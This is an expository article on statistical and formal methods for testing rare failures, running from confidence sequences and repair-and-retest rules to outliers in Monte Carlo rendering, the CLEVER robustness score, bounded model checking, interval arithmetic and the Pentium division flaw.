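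Researchers who use alpha spending choose a function α(*t*) beforehand, which sets how much of the permitted error they may have used once a fraction *t* of the planned data has arrived. It rises from 0 at the start to α at the end. At each inspection, they may use whatever has become available since the last one. One common choice, α ln(1 + (*e* − 1)*t*), allows 3.1 percentage points by halfway when α = 5%. Another, named after O'Brien and Fleming, allows only 0.6 points by then, so only an extreme early result can stop the trial. DeMets and Lan report that researchers who deliberately time their inspections to exploit a trend can double the error rate in the worst case, but that the commonly used functions allow much less abuse.

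**Confidence sequences** go further, since they don't require a planned end. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every test, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a simple way to build one for an error rate δ:

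1. Give the interval after test *n* an error allowance of δ*ₙ* = 6δ/(π²*n*²). These allowances add up to δ, because the sum of 1/*n*² over all *n* is π²/6.
2. Use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the margin for that allowance, √(ln(2/δ*ₙ*)/(2*n*)).

The tester may then stop for any reason, including that the latest result looks good. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that validity at all times is equivalent to validity under every stopping rule. The less obvious half of the proof considers the worst rule, which stops as soon as an interval misses the true value. If the guarantee holds under that rule, the chance that any interval ever misses must be at most δ.

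After 10,000 tests, this construction gives a 95% margin of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a single use of Hoeffding's inequality. That margin may be acceptable for measuring a language model's average score, and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences to end benchmark runs early. But it is far too wide for failure rates around one in 1,000. For those, a tester can split α among the possible numbers of failures, assigning half to zero failures, a quarter to one, an eighth to two, and so on. These shares never add up to more than α, however long the tests continue.

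Some correction is clearly worth using if anyone might act on an early result. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reports a simulation in which checking results 100 times without correction produced false findings in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for a method designed for continuous monitoring.

### Testing, repairing and testing again

In safety-critical work, a failure usually leads to a repair, after which testing resumes. The cautious rule from the previous section restarts the count at zero, but Littlewood and Wright point out that this ignores the failure itself. Even without repairs, a system that kept retaking the same test would eventually pass it by luck.

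For a reactor protection system with the same target, they start from a uniform prior, which lowers each of the totals above by one, to 4,602 demands with no failures or 6,635 with one. The total doesn't depend on when the failures occur. If the first comes on demand 1,000, the repaired system has to pass another 5,635 demands, more than the original test required. If it comes on demand 4,602, the last of the original test, the repaired system has to pass another 2,033.

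Littlewood and Wright were uneasy about that last result because it lets a system that has just failed take an easier test. They preferred to state the requirement as a prediction, such as a sufficient probability that the next 1,000 demands will all succeed. If this probability is set at about 82%, the initial test again takes 4,602 demands without a failure. But one failure now raises the total required to 9,681 demands, so the next test is always longer than the first.

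| First failure occurs on demand | Further clean demands if the count restarts | Further demands to bound *p* | Further demands to predict the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,680 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,681 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,648 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 5,079 |

Both rules assume that the repair leaves the failure probability unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair works, but Littlewood and Wright defend it because the fault may have contributed very little to that probability. It is too optimistic if the repair introduces a worse fault, which they acknowledge their model does not cover. An assessor who worries about both an early failure and a bad repair could reasonably require the longer of the two tests, though even that does not limit the damage a repair might do before testing resumes.

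### Trying the same input again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next. Let *q* be the chance that a particular input fails on one try. The failure probability *p* is then the average of *q* over all inputs. For an input drawn at random and tried *k* times, with independent tries, the chance of at least one failure is

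1 − E[(1 − *q*)^*k*],

where E means the average over inputs. This can be very different from 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which would be correct only if every input had the same *q*. The following systems all fail on 1% of single tries:

| How the failures are distributed | At least one failure in 10 tries | At least one failure in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every input fails 1% of the time | 9.6% | 63% |
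| 2% of inputs fail half the time | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% of inputs fail every time | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Both systems have an average failure rate of 1%, but their failures affect users differently. A user of the system in the top row can usually solve the problem by trying again. In the bottom row, most users never see a failure, but anyone with a bad input gets one every time.

Repeated tries of one input overlap just as the frames of a clip do, with ρ equal to the variance of *q* divided by *p*(1 − *p*). In the table, ρ is 0 in the top row, about 0.5 in the middle and 1 at the bottom. A tester who only wants to estimate *p* should therefore use a new input for each run. Repeats help show whether failures are spread thinly across inputs or concentrated on a few.

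Test results can be impossible to interpret when a report confuses the number of inputs with the number of tries. Kaur's example is the published safety information for Anthropic's Claude 2, which gave harmful responses to four of 328 test prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts. Those four prompts could have produced from four to 20 harmful responses, so the failure rate per response could be between 0.24% and 1.2%.

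In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of variation. Their benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in 136 families of four similar questions. They asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, the average for these five fell to 85.8%.

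That stricter test requires 16 correct answers in a row, so scores were bound to fall somewhat. If every try had an independent chance of success of about 97%, the models would have passed only about 60% of families. They did much better because their failures were concentrated on certain questions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions and right all four times on 97.5%, so trying again made almost no difference. The weakest, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 83.6% and 52.6%, so it got many questions right on some tries and wrong on others. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall on the strict test came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

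Rewording a question gave more new information than repeating it. Failures on different questions in the same family were only weakly correlated, with ρ between 0.09 and 0.20 for the 12 best models, so the design effect for a family of four is at most 1.6. However, different models often failed on the same wording. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. Models answered that question wrong in 78 of 108 tries and gave 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined.

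These failure rates don't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had answered wrong. Six tries are also too few to show that a model answers any particular question reliably. Even if it's correct all six times, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for that question is 39%.

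## Why do rare, very large values mislead sampling?

Most of the tests so far end in a pass or a failure. Testers also measure quantities such as running times, rounding errors and financial losses, and want to know their average or maximum. These quantities can have a *rare bright outlier*, a value that is very rare but so large that it dominates the average or sets the maximum.

Such values are visible in computer graphics. To colour a pixel, a renderer traces random light paths from the camera as they bounce around the scene, until they reach a light source or the program stops tracing them. It divides the light each path carries by the probability of choosing that path, then averages the results. The division keeps the average correct in the long run, because a path that is picked half as often counts twice as much. But if a path carries a lot of light and has a very low probability,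 the result is enormous, and one such path can leave a bright dot, which graphics programmers call a *firefly*, on a dark wall.

Tracing more paths will eventually average a firefly away, but *Firefly Detection with Half Buffers* (Jeffery, 2018) describes the time this takes as prohibitive. *Firefly removal in Monte Carlo rendering with adaptive Median of meaNs* (Buisine, Delepoulle and Renaud, 2021) shows a scene that still has fireflies after 100,000 paths per pixel.

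### Too high or too low

*Reweighting Firefly Samples for Improved Finite-Sample Monte Carlo Estimates* (Zirr, Hanika and Dachsbacher, 2018) explains why estimates from a limited sample go wrong. If a renderer draws *n* paths to estimate a true average *E*, a single path with a value above *nE* adds more than *E* to the estimate, which is then too high even if every other path is black. If the sample contains no such path, the estimate is on average too low, because part of the light is missing. The estimate is right in the long run only because a few large overestimates offset many small underestimates.

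Values above *nE* must also be rare, because if they occurred more than once in *n* draws on average, they alone would push the true average above *E*. A sample of size *n* therefore has at least a 37% chance of containing none.

Suppose a quantity equals 1 except once in a million draws, when it is 5 million. Its true mean is about 6, and the outlier accounts for five-sixths of that. A tester who takes 100,000 draws has a 90% chance of seeing only ones and estimating the mean as 1. The tester has a 9% chance of seeing exactly one outlier, which gives an estimate of about 51, and no sample of this size can give an estimate close to 6.

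With ten times as many draws, the tester still has a 37% chance of missing the outlier. The tester needs about 70 million draws to reduce the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, to a tenth of the mean.

### Why the error bar fails when it is needed

Testers usually estimate the standard error by dividing the sample's standard deviation by √*n*. In a sample of 100,000 ones, that standard deviation is zero, so the tester would report a mean of 1 with no uncertainty. The true standard deviation is 5,000, which gives a standard error of about 16. If the sample contains one outlier, the estimated standard error rises to 50, and the usual 95% interval runs from −47 to 149.

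That interval contains the true mean, but the tester gets one like it only after seeing an outlier. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true mean in fewer than 10% of campaigns. This happens because the outlier accounts for most of the mean and nearly all of the variance. A sample without it underestimates both, so the error bar is smallest when the estimate is furthest off.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a general result of this kind for importance sampling, which draws from a more convenient distribution and reweights the results. Practitioners often stop sampling once the measured variance falls below a chosen tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, for a small tolerance, this rule will very probably stop by a sample size that is the same for every problem of a given scale, no matter how many samples the problem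 needs. That size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters mainly in principle. But they also found the measured error misleadingly small in an ordinary example with up to a million draws.

They suggest checking instead what share of the total weight comes from the largest weight, averaged over repeated runs. A large share is a warning that a few draws dominate the result. However, they point out that this check can also fail. Their counterexample is similar to the one above, with about one weight in *N* equal to roughly *N*/2 and the rest equal to 1/2. Runs of far fewer than *N* draws will usually contain only the small weights.

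The measured variance can mislead even when it isn't zero. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes samplers that find many moderate contributions, so the variance looks reliable even though the estimate is far too low. In *heavy-tailed* distributions, larger values become rarer so slowly that the variance may be infinite. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) shows an average of such values still making big jumps after 100,000 draws.

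Pass/fail results are safer because no value can exceed 1. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated language-model benchmarks and found that, with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this shortfall and requires no further information about the model.

A sample can put an upper bound on a quantity's mean only if the tester knows a limit on how large the quantity can be. Suppose all 100,000 draws equal one. The rule of three then shows with 95% confidence that other values have a probability of at most 3 in 100,000. If no value can exceed 5 million, the mean is at most 1 + 0.00003 × 5,000,000, or about 151. The limit of 5 million has to come from analysing the system, because it can't be inferred from the sample.

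### What the remedies discard

One way renderers suppress fireflies is **clamping**, which replaces every value above a chosen limit with the limit itself. This limits the variance, but Zirr and colleagues found that it severely darkened the parts of an image that should be bright.

**Outlier rejection** discards suspicious values. Pajot, Barthe and Paulin use a milder version in *Sample-Space Bright Spots Removal Using Density Estimation*, which sets an unusually bright sample aside and readmits it if others of similar brightness appear. In the example above, the second outlier would appear after two million draws on average.

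**Median of means** divides the sample into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. A single outlier can distort only one group's average. With 21 groups, the estimate stays at 1 until 11 of them contain an outlier, and the tester would need about 15 million draws for an even chance of that.

These are the results for the example with 100,000 draws, when the true mean is 6:

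| Method | Estimate with no outlier (90% of samples) | Estimate with one outlier (9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 51 |
| Clamping at 100 | 1 | 1.001 |
| Outlier rejection | 1 | 1 |
| Median of 21 group averages | 1 | 1 |

The remedies make the estimate much more stable by removing the outlier's contribution, which is most of the correct answer. None of them can help in the 90% of samples that contain no outlier. Buisine and colleagues use the plain average when the group averages are nearly equal and their median otherwise. But a sample of ones has equal group averages, so this rule would report the plain average, which is 1.

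Buisine and colleagues note that a freak value is also hard to distinguish from the first sign of something important. Jeffery, who works at DreamWorks, divides the samples for each image into two halves and treats a bright pixel as a real highlight if it appears in both. This works for a highlight that many paths reach, but an outlier that occurs once in the sample can appear in only one half, so the method would remove it.

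Zirr and colleagues scale bright samples down more when there are fewer similar ones, which preserves more of the light. In a picture of a bathroom rendered with 1,024 paths per pixel, this reduced the typical error from 0.763 to 0.511. But they discard a very bright sample if there are no similar ones, because they found no sensible weight for it.

Losing some light is often worthwhile in a film, because a flickering dot is more distracting than a slightly dark reflection. But an insurer estimating average losses would be unwise to discard a very large value, because it could be the loss that bankrupts the company.

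### What the largest observed value shows

A tester may care more about the maximum than the average, for instance when a program has to finish before a deadline. After *n* independent draws, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a new draw exceeding the largest so far is at most about 3/*n*, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

This limits how often a new value will be larger, but not how much larger it can be. After 100,000 ones, the tester can conclude that at most three draws in 100,000 exceed 1. That is true in the example, but the draws that exceed 1 are five million times larger.

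*Extreme value theory* tries to estimate the true maximum by extrapolation. The tester divides the draws into batches, records the largest value in each and studies how these maxima are spread. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, rely on a theorem by Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko. If the distribution of the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles down as the batches grow, it must belong to one of three families. One of them, the *reverse Weibull*, has a finite upper end *a*:

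P(maximum ≤ *y*) = exp(−((*a* − *y*)/*b*)^*c*) for *y* < *a*,

where *b* sets the spread and *c* the shape. By fitting this curve to the batch maxima, the tester can estimate *a* even though no draw has reached it.

The method works well for numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In a batch of 1,024, the chance that all are below *y* is *y*^1024. When *y* is near 1, this is almost exactly exp(−1,024(1 − *y*)), which is a reverse Weibull curve with *a* = 1, *b* = 1/1,024 and *c* = 1. The maxima typically fall about 0.001 short of 1, and the tester can use their spread to correct for the shortfall.

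Now suppose that one draw in a million gives 10. In 500 batches of 1,024, there is a 60% chance that this never happens. The curve then fits the maxima just as well as before and still gives an estimate of 1, when the true maximum is 10. The extrapolation assumes that the distribution continues smoothly from the largest observed values to the upper end, and an isolated spike violates that assumption. As with RoMA's bell curve, a good fit to the values already drawn can't rule out such a spike. The theorem can't either, because it describes what happens as batches grow without limit and doesn't establish whether 1,024 draws are enough.

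### The CLEVER robustness score

Weng and colleagues used this kind of extrapolation in CLEVER, a score that measures the robustness of image classifiers. A classifier may misclassify an image after a change too small for people to notice. CLEVER estimates a size below which no change to the image can cause this error.

Let *g* be the classifier's score for the correct class minus its score for a rival class. At the original image *x*₀, *g* is positive, and the rival wins only if *g* falls below zero. If *L* is the steepest slope of *g* anywhere near the image, *g* can't reach zero within a distance of

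*g*(*x*₀)/*L*.

For example, if *g*(*x*₀) = 2 and *L* = 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can make the rival win. This bound holds in the worst case if *L* is correct. To estimate *L*, CLEVER computes the slope at random points around the image, in 500 batches of 1,024 points. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest slope from each batch and uses the distribution's upper endpoint as the estimate.

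Underestimating *L* makes the classifier look safer than it is. The curve fitted nearly all of Weng and colleagues' images well, but the resulting scores were sometimes too high. On Inception-v3, a large network, an attack algorithm found a successful change smaller than the score for up to 25% of images. On two other large networks, the figure was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues describe the gaps on Inception-v3 as fairly small. But an attack finds only some of the changes that work, so the scores could have been too high for other images too.

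Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Goodfellow's counterexample adds a function that rounds each input value to one of a fixed number of levels, so its graph looks like a staircase. CLEVER requires a finite slope, so Goodfellow replaced the vertical jumps with short, steep ramps. If the ramps take up a fraction δ of the staircase's width, the slope is 1/δ on the ramps and zero everywhere else.

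Suppose the input is a single number and δ is one in 100 million. There is then a 99.5% chance that all 512,000 of CLEVER's random points fall on flat parts. When they do, CLEVER finds a slope of zero and rates the classifier as extremely robust, although the classifier's steepest slope is now about 100 million times what it was. The staircase still has an average slope of 1, but all of that slope comes from ramps that the sampling almost never hits.

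In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that they intended the score for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can ignore the staircase when computing slopes, because rounding barely changes the image. They tested this on 100 images with two steps of this kind, coarser colours and JPEG compression, and both lowered the average score somewhat. Weng and colleagues concluded that this resolved Goodfellow's concerns.

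It does resolve them for a rounding step the designer knows about, and Goodfellow had already accepted that users who recognise the problem may be able to fix it. The more serious objection was that CLEVER gives no warning when it fails. Numerical rounding inside a network can also hide steep slopes, and a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the sampling missed those slopes.

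In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) measured such errors by calculating the exact steepest slope of some small networks. For networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, the largest sampled slope was 42% too low on average, and CLEVER's estimate was 37% too low. An error of 37% makes the estimated safe distance 59% too large. On synthetic data, the largest sampled slope was 33% too low, but CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high. Extrapolation therefore corrected little of the error in one case and overshot in the other, and a user without the exact answer wouldn't know which had happened. Analytic upper bounds avoid this uncertainty, though they can be far too high. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, still presents CLEVER as the extreme-value method for estimating the steepest slope.

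### An infinite loop in a renderer

Rare coincidences can also affect the renderer's own code. *CHECK_RARE and making sense of unusual occurrences* (Matt Pharr, 2018) reports that rendering *The Lego Batman Movie* took about 13 million billion rays, so a coincidence with a one-in-a-billion chance per ray would happen millions of times.

Pharr's example comes from pbrt, a renderer that Google was using to generate synthetic data. One job never finished because the program was stuck in a routine that finds where a function crosses zero. The routine keeps an interval [*a*, *b*] that contains the crossing and tries to shrink it. It uses the function's slope at one end to guess where the crossing is, or takes the midpoint if that guess falls outside the interval. In this job, the guess from *a* landed exactly on *b*, and the guess from *b* landed exactly on *a*. The code accepted guesses at the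 endpoints, so it alternated between the two forever.

Pharr had chosen the method because it was supposed to make progress at every step, and he writes that such a coincidence had seemed "completely unimaginable". The fix was to replace "less than" with "less than or equal to" in one comparison and make the matching change in the other. An endless run is the most extreme kind of rare outlier, because a single one makes the average running time infinite. No number of normal runs would have shown that this could happen. Checking whether every accepted guess must shrink the interval would have exposed the fault without estimating how likely it was.

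Some rare events in a renderer are legitimate, which makes it hard to write checks that stop the program whenever something unexpected happens. For example, pbrt uses two formulas to decide whether light can pass through a surface. They should agree, but rounding errors occasionally make them differ. The program can ignore the affected ray, but if the formulas disagreed often, ignoring those rays would hide a bug. Pharr therefore wrote CHECK_RARE, which takes a condition and a maximum frequency, in this case one in a million. It counts how often the condition is true and reports an error at the end of the run if the rate is significantly above the limit.

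Pharr describes the threshold as two standard deviations, but the published code subtracts twice the variance, which is a much smaller number. In 10 million checks, a condition with a one-in-a-million probability should be true about ten times. The code raises an alarm at 11 or more, which would happen in 42% of runs. Two standard deviations would put the threshold at 19, which would be reached in 0.7% of runs. Pharr considers the exact threshold unimportant because most checks run very often and a false alarm leads to little more than an investigation. The stricter threshold would also miss more bugs. If the condition occurred at twice the permitted rate, that threshold would raise no alarm in 38% of runs.

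An alarm that meets the stricter threshold is good evidence that something happens too often. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the rate is within the limit, especially after few checks. If the condition has never been true in 100,000 checks, its rate could still be as high as 30 times the limit of one in a million, by the rule of three.

Pharr reports that CHECK_RARE has found more than enough bugs to justify the small effort. But it ignores the consequences of the events it counts, so one wrong pixel counts the same as one endless loop. The programmer also has to think of the condition beforehand, which is difficult when the event seems unimaginable. And because CHECK_RARE gives its results when the program exits, even a check on exactly the right condition would not have reported the infinite loop.

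## How is a worst case computed?

The most direct way to compute a worst case is to try every input. A computer can do that for a function of one 32-bit number, but for most programs it would take far too long. The alternatives handle groups of inputs at once, which requires some knowledge of how the program works.

### Trying every input

In *There's Only Four Billion Floats*, Dawson (2014) recommended testing functions of one *float*, a 32-bit number that can have a fractional part, on every possible input. Running such a function on all 2^32 bit patterns takes about 90 seconds. A blog post had published fast new rounding functions, and Dawson found that the one for rounding up gave wrong answers for many numbers, including 1. Programmers who speed up an existing function can use the slow version as a test oracle, comparing its results with those of the new one.

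A common way to round to the nearest whole number is to add 0.5 and round down. Among floats small enough to have a fractional part, this fails on exactly one, the largest float below 0.5 (about 0.49999997). The exact sum is halfway between two floats, and the processor rounds it up to 1, so the function returns 1 instead of 0. As with Math.abs, a million random tests would almost certainly miss this input.

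A 64-bit input, or a pair of 32-bit inputs, has 2^64 possible values. Testing all of them at a billion per second would take 585 years.

Some safety-critical software has much smaller inputs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) reports testing a control algorithm already in service at 320 cases per second on each processor core. Software that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes/no flags has 2^27 (134 million) possible inputs, and a 32-core machine could test them all at that rate in under four hours. Nearly all of that time would go to running the oracle, an executable version of the specification, because the software alone ran about a million cases per second per core.

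Ashmore also suggests "partial exhaustive" testing for software that monitors a system and shuts it down in dangerous conditions. If only a few million inputs call for a shutdown, testers can try all of them and establish that the software never fails to request one. They still need other evidence about unnecessary shutdowns, since they haven't tested the remaining inputs.

For inputs such as trees or diagrams, which can be arbitrarily large, testers can try every valid input up to a chosen size. This gives a proof only for inputs up to that size. Coppit, Yang and colleagues applied the method to a program that analyses how component failures combine, in *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*.

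A little mathematics can make an otherwise hopeless search feasible. Multiplying two complex numbers involves four 32-bit floats, which have 2^128 possible combinations. Doubling an input doesn't change the relative rounding error, so inputs that differ only by a factor of two don't need separate checks, and a few simple bounds rule out most of the other combinations. About a hundred billion remained, and a laptop found the worst one in a few hours.

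Lefèvre, Ly and Zimmermann went much further in *Computing hard-to-round cases of sin, cos, tan in double precision* and searched 64-bit inputs. A mathematical library should return the representable number closest to the true sine, but the true value may lie so close to a rounding boundary that the library needs many extra binary digits to decide which number is closest. In such cases, a long run of identical digits follows the ones the library keeps. The researchers searched for the longest run for any input of 1,024 or more, which meant checking about 4.6 × 10^18 numbers.

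Calculating one sine precisely enough takes about 12,000 processor cycles. They reduced this to a few cycles in three steps:

1. Group inputs whose spacing is almost a multiple of 2π, so that the sine changes very slowly from one to the next.
2. Approximate the sine in each group by a cubic polynomial, whose next value takes only three additions, and calculate a limit on the approximation error.
3. Use the slow calculation only for inputs whose approximate sine is within that limit of a rounding boundary.

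The whole search for the sine takes less than two weeks on up to 16 machines with 512 cores each.

If the extra digits were random, each range between two powers of two would contain about 1,024 inputs with a run of at least 43 identical digits. The search found an average of 1,034. Random digits would produce only about one run of 63 or more in the entire search, but Lefèvre and colleagues list nine, the longest with 68. In eight of the nine, the sine is almost exactly 1 or −1. A random sample would have supported the random-digit model, which predicts common cases very well but underestimates the longest run by about five digits.

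### Unrolling a program

*Bounded model checking* turns a program into a logical formula and uses a solver to look for an input that breaks the specification. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) gives the general form, *E* ∧ ¬*P*, where *E* describes every execution within a chosen bound and *P* is the property that should hold. For Math.abs, *E* defines the result as *x* if *x* ≥ 0 and −*x* otherwise, in 32-bit arithmetic, and ¬*P* means that the result is negative. Only *x* = −2,147,483,648 satisfies both. A solver can find this value without trying every input, because it fixes some bits, works out what follows for the rest and discards whole groups of values that lead to a contradiction.

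Loops are harder, because the solver needs a formula of fixed length. *Kani* (2026), which describes a checker for the programming language Rust, explains the usual solution:

1. Replace the loop with *k* copies of its body.
2. After the last copy, add an *unwinding assertion*, a check that the loop would have stopped by then.
3. Translate the resulting program, which has no loops, into a formula and give it to the solver.

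If the solver finds values that violate the property, those values are a concrete counterexample. If it proves that no values violate either the property or the unwinding assertion, the property holds for every execution. If only the unwinding assertion fails, the property holds for executions of up to *k* repetitions, and nothing is known about longer ones. Loops that always repeat a fixed number of times don't have this problem. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) gives the example of the encryption standard ML-KEM, where loops run over exactly 256 coefficients.

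Suppose a program copies a message into a 16-byte buffer, one byte at a time, without checking the message's length. With *k* = 10, the solver finds no error, but a 17-byte message overflows the buffer. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) warns that bounded proofs "can easily convey a false sense of correctness", because nothing guarantees that a bug will show up on small inputs. Engineers also often replace other functions with simplified versions to keep the formula manageable, and an error in a simplified version can hide a bug at any *k*.

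Some loops are meant to run forever. An industrial controller, for example, repeatedly reads its sensors, calculates and sets its outputs. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) checks a controller for a stairwell light and finds a violation with *k* = 2, because a timer keeps the light on after the motion sensor stops detecting motion. Unrolling can find such violations, but no finite number of copies can prove that there are none.

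*k-induction* can prove that a property holds at every step, however long the program runs. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) describes its two parts for the same kind of controller. The base case checks that the property holds for the first *k* steps from the start. The inductive step shows that whenever the property has held for *k* steps in a row, from any state, it also holds for the next one.

One example is a three-bit counter, which can hold any number from 0 to 7. It starts at 0, adds one at each step and goes back to 0 after 4. The property to check is that it never reaches 7.

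- With *k* = 1, the inductive step fails, because a counter at 6 satisfies the property and then moves to 7. The real counter never reaches 6, but the inductive step doesn't take the starting value into account.
- With *k* = 2, it fails because of the sequence 5, 6, 7.
- With *k* = 3, it succeeds, because a longer sequence would need a value that leads to 5, and there is none (4 leads to 0).

If the counter could also pause, it could stay at 6 for any number of steps before moving to 7, so no *k* would be large enough. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of one such tool, explains that this is a common reason for failing to prove true properties, and that the standard remedy is to add an *invariant*, a further fact that holds at every step. Here, adding the invariant that the counter never exceeds 4 makes *k* = 1 sufficient. Language models can now suggest invariants, and the solver checks each suggestion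 before using it, so a wrong one wastes time but can't produce a false proof. Without a suitable invariant, the tool reports "unknown".

A *completeness threshold* is a bound large enough to make a bounded check conclusive. *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues) states that one exists for every finite model and every property in a standard logic for describing behaviour over time. For the three-bit counter it is four steps, since by then the counter has taken every value it ever will. But thresholds can be enormous. A 32-bit counter that counts up from 0 and fails only at its largest value needs 4,294,967,295 steps. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* applies the idea to array sizes, looking for a small set of sizes such that checking a program at those sizes proves it safe at every size. In the buffer example, any such set must include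 a size above 16.

### Calculating with intervals

Solvers work on individual bits, which can be very slow for long numerical calculations. A faster method, *interval arithmetic*, replaces each number with a range and calculates a range for the result. If *x* lies between 0 and 1 and *y* between 2 and 3, then *x* + *y* lies between 2 and 4. The top of the final range is a worst-case bound, provided the computer always rounds the lower end of a range down and the upper end up.

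The bound can be much too high. For example, the maximum of *x*(1 − *x*) for *x* between 0 and 1 is 0.25. Both *x* and 1 − *x* lie in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic puts their product in [0, 1] and gives an upper bound of 1. To reach 1, *x* would have to be 1 in the first factor and 0 in the second. Interval arithmetic over-approximates because it treats the two factors as unrelated and so includes this impossible combination.

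Splitting the input range into pieces reduces the error, because the factors have less room to disagree within a piece. The bound for the whole range is then the highest bound for any piece:

| Equal pieces | A piece with the highest bound | Range of 1 − *x* there | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 1 |
| 2 | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | 0.5 |
| 4 | [0.25, 0.5] | [0.5, 0.75] | 0.375 |
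| 8 | [0.375, 0.5] | [0.5, 0.625] | 0.3125 |

With any even number *n* of pieces, the bound is 0.25 + 1/(2*n*), so doubling the number of pieces halves the excess.

Suppose the specification requires the result to be at most 0.3. With eight pieces, the bound is 0.3125, which is a false alarm because the true maximum is within the limit. Using sixteen pieces lowers the bound to 0.28125, which proves the property, but many of those pieces are unnecessary. With four pieces, the outer two already have a bound of 0.25, so only the inner two need further splitting.

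*Branch and bound* automates this. It calculates a bound for each piece, sets aside the pieces that are certainly safe, and splits the others. For a limit of 0.3, it finishes with eight pieces of different sizes instead of 16 equal ones. It can also test a point in each doubtful piece. If the limit were 0.2, testing *x* = 0.5 would give 0.25, a real counterexample, and the search could stop.

The method can fail to finish when the limit is very close to the true maximum. For a limit of exactly 0.25, every bound from the table's formula is slightly too high, no matter how small the pieces are. Rewriting *x*(1 − *x*) as 0.25 − (*x* − 0.5)² solves this. A square is never negative, so interval arithmetic gives the exact bound of 0.25 without any splitting. The tightness of a bound therefore depends on how the programmer wrote the calculation as well as on what it computes. The same problem arises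 when neural network verifiers pass ranges through many layers.

### Turning samples into a proof

Samples alone don't limit what a function does between them, but they do when combined with a limit on its slope. Suppose a tester evaluates a function at evenly spaced points, including both ends of the range, with a distance *h* between neighbours. Every other input is at most *h*/2 from one of these points. If the slope is never steeper than *L*, the function can rise by at most *Lh*/2 over that distance, so

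maximum ≤ largest sampled value + *Lh*/2.

A *Lipschitz constant* *L* is a limit on how steep a function can be. For *x*(1 − *x*) with *x* between 0 and 1, the slope is 1 − 2*x*, which lies between −1 and 1, so *L* = 1. Sampling at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gives a largest value of 0.25. Every point is within 0.125 of a sample, so the function can't exceed 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. Halving the spacing between samples lowers this bound to 0.3125. Interval arithmetic happens to give the same two bounds with four and eight pieces.

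The proof holds only if *L* is an upper bound on the slope. Sampling slopes at random, as CLEVER does, only estimates this bound, so *L* has to be derived analytically, for example by applying interval arithmetic to the formula for the slope.

A valid *L* also shows when the grid is too coarse. Suppose a function on [0, 1] equals 1 everywhere except for a triangular spike that is one millionth wide and rises by 5 million. Its steepest slope is 10^13. A grid of about 100,000 points will probably miss the spike, so every sampled value will be 1. But *Lh*/2 is about 50 million, so the bound is too. The bound is ten times too high but still valid, and the tester can see from its size that the samples reveal very little about the worst case.

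The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If ten points are enough for one input, a grid needs 1,000 points for three inputs and ten billion for ten. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so even two values per pixel would require about 10^236 points.

Choosing the points more cleverly cannot avoid this if the tester knows only *L*. Divide the input space into cells with sides of length *h*. If there are fewer points than cells, at least one cell contains no point. A function could rise to *Lh*/2 in the middle of that cell and be zero everywhere outside it without exceeding the slope limit. Every sample would be zero, so the tester could not distinguish this function from one that is zero everywhere. To do better, the tester has to know more about the function, which is why Lefèvre and colleagues used the sine's regular repetition.

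The rule of three gives the same limit on how often failures occur whether the system has one input or a million. The slope method limits the largest value anywhere, but it can't be used on a function that jumps, as many programs do at an "if" statement, because no finite slope limit *L* exists.

### The Pentium division flaw

A worst-case analysis can find errors that random tests rarely find, such as the Pentium's division flaw, which affects about one random division in nine billion. Intel released the chip in 1993 and discovered the flaw in its own tests in mid-1994. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million, according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the faulty circuit from microscope images.

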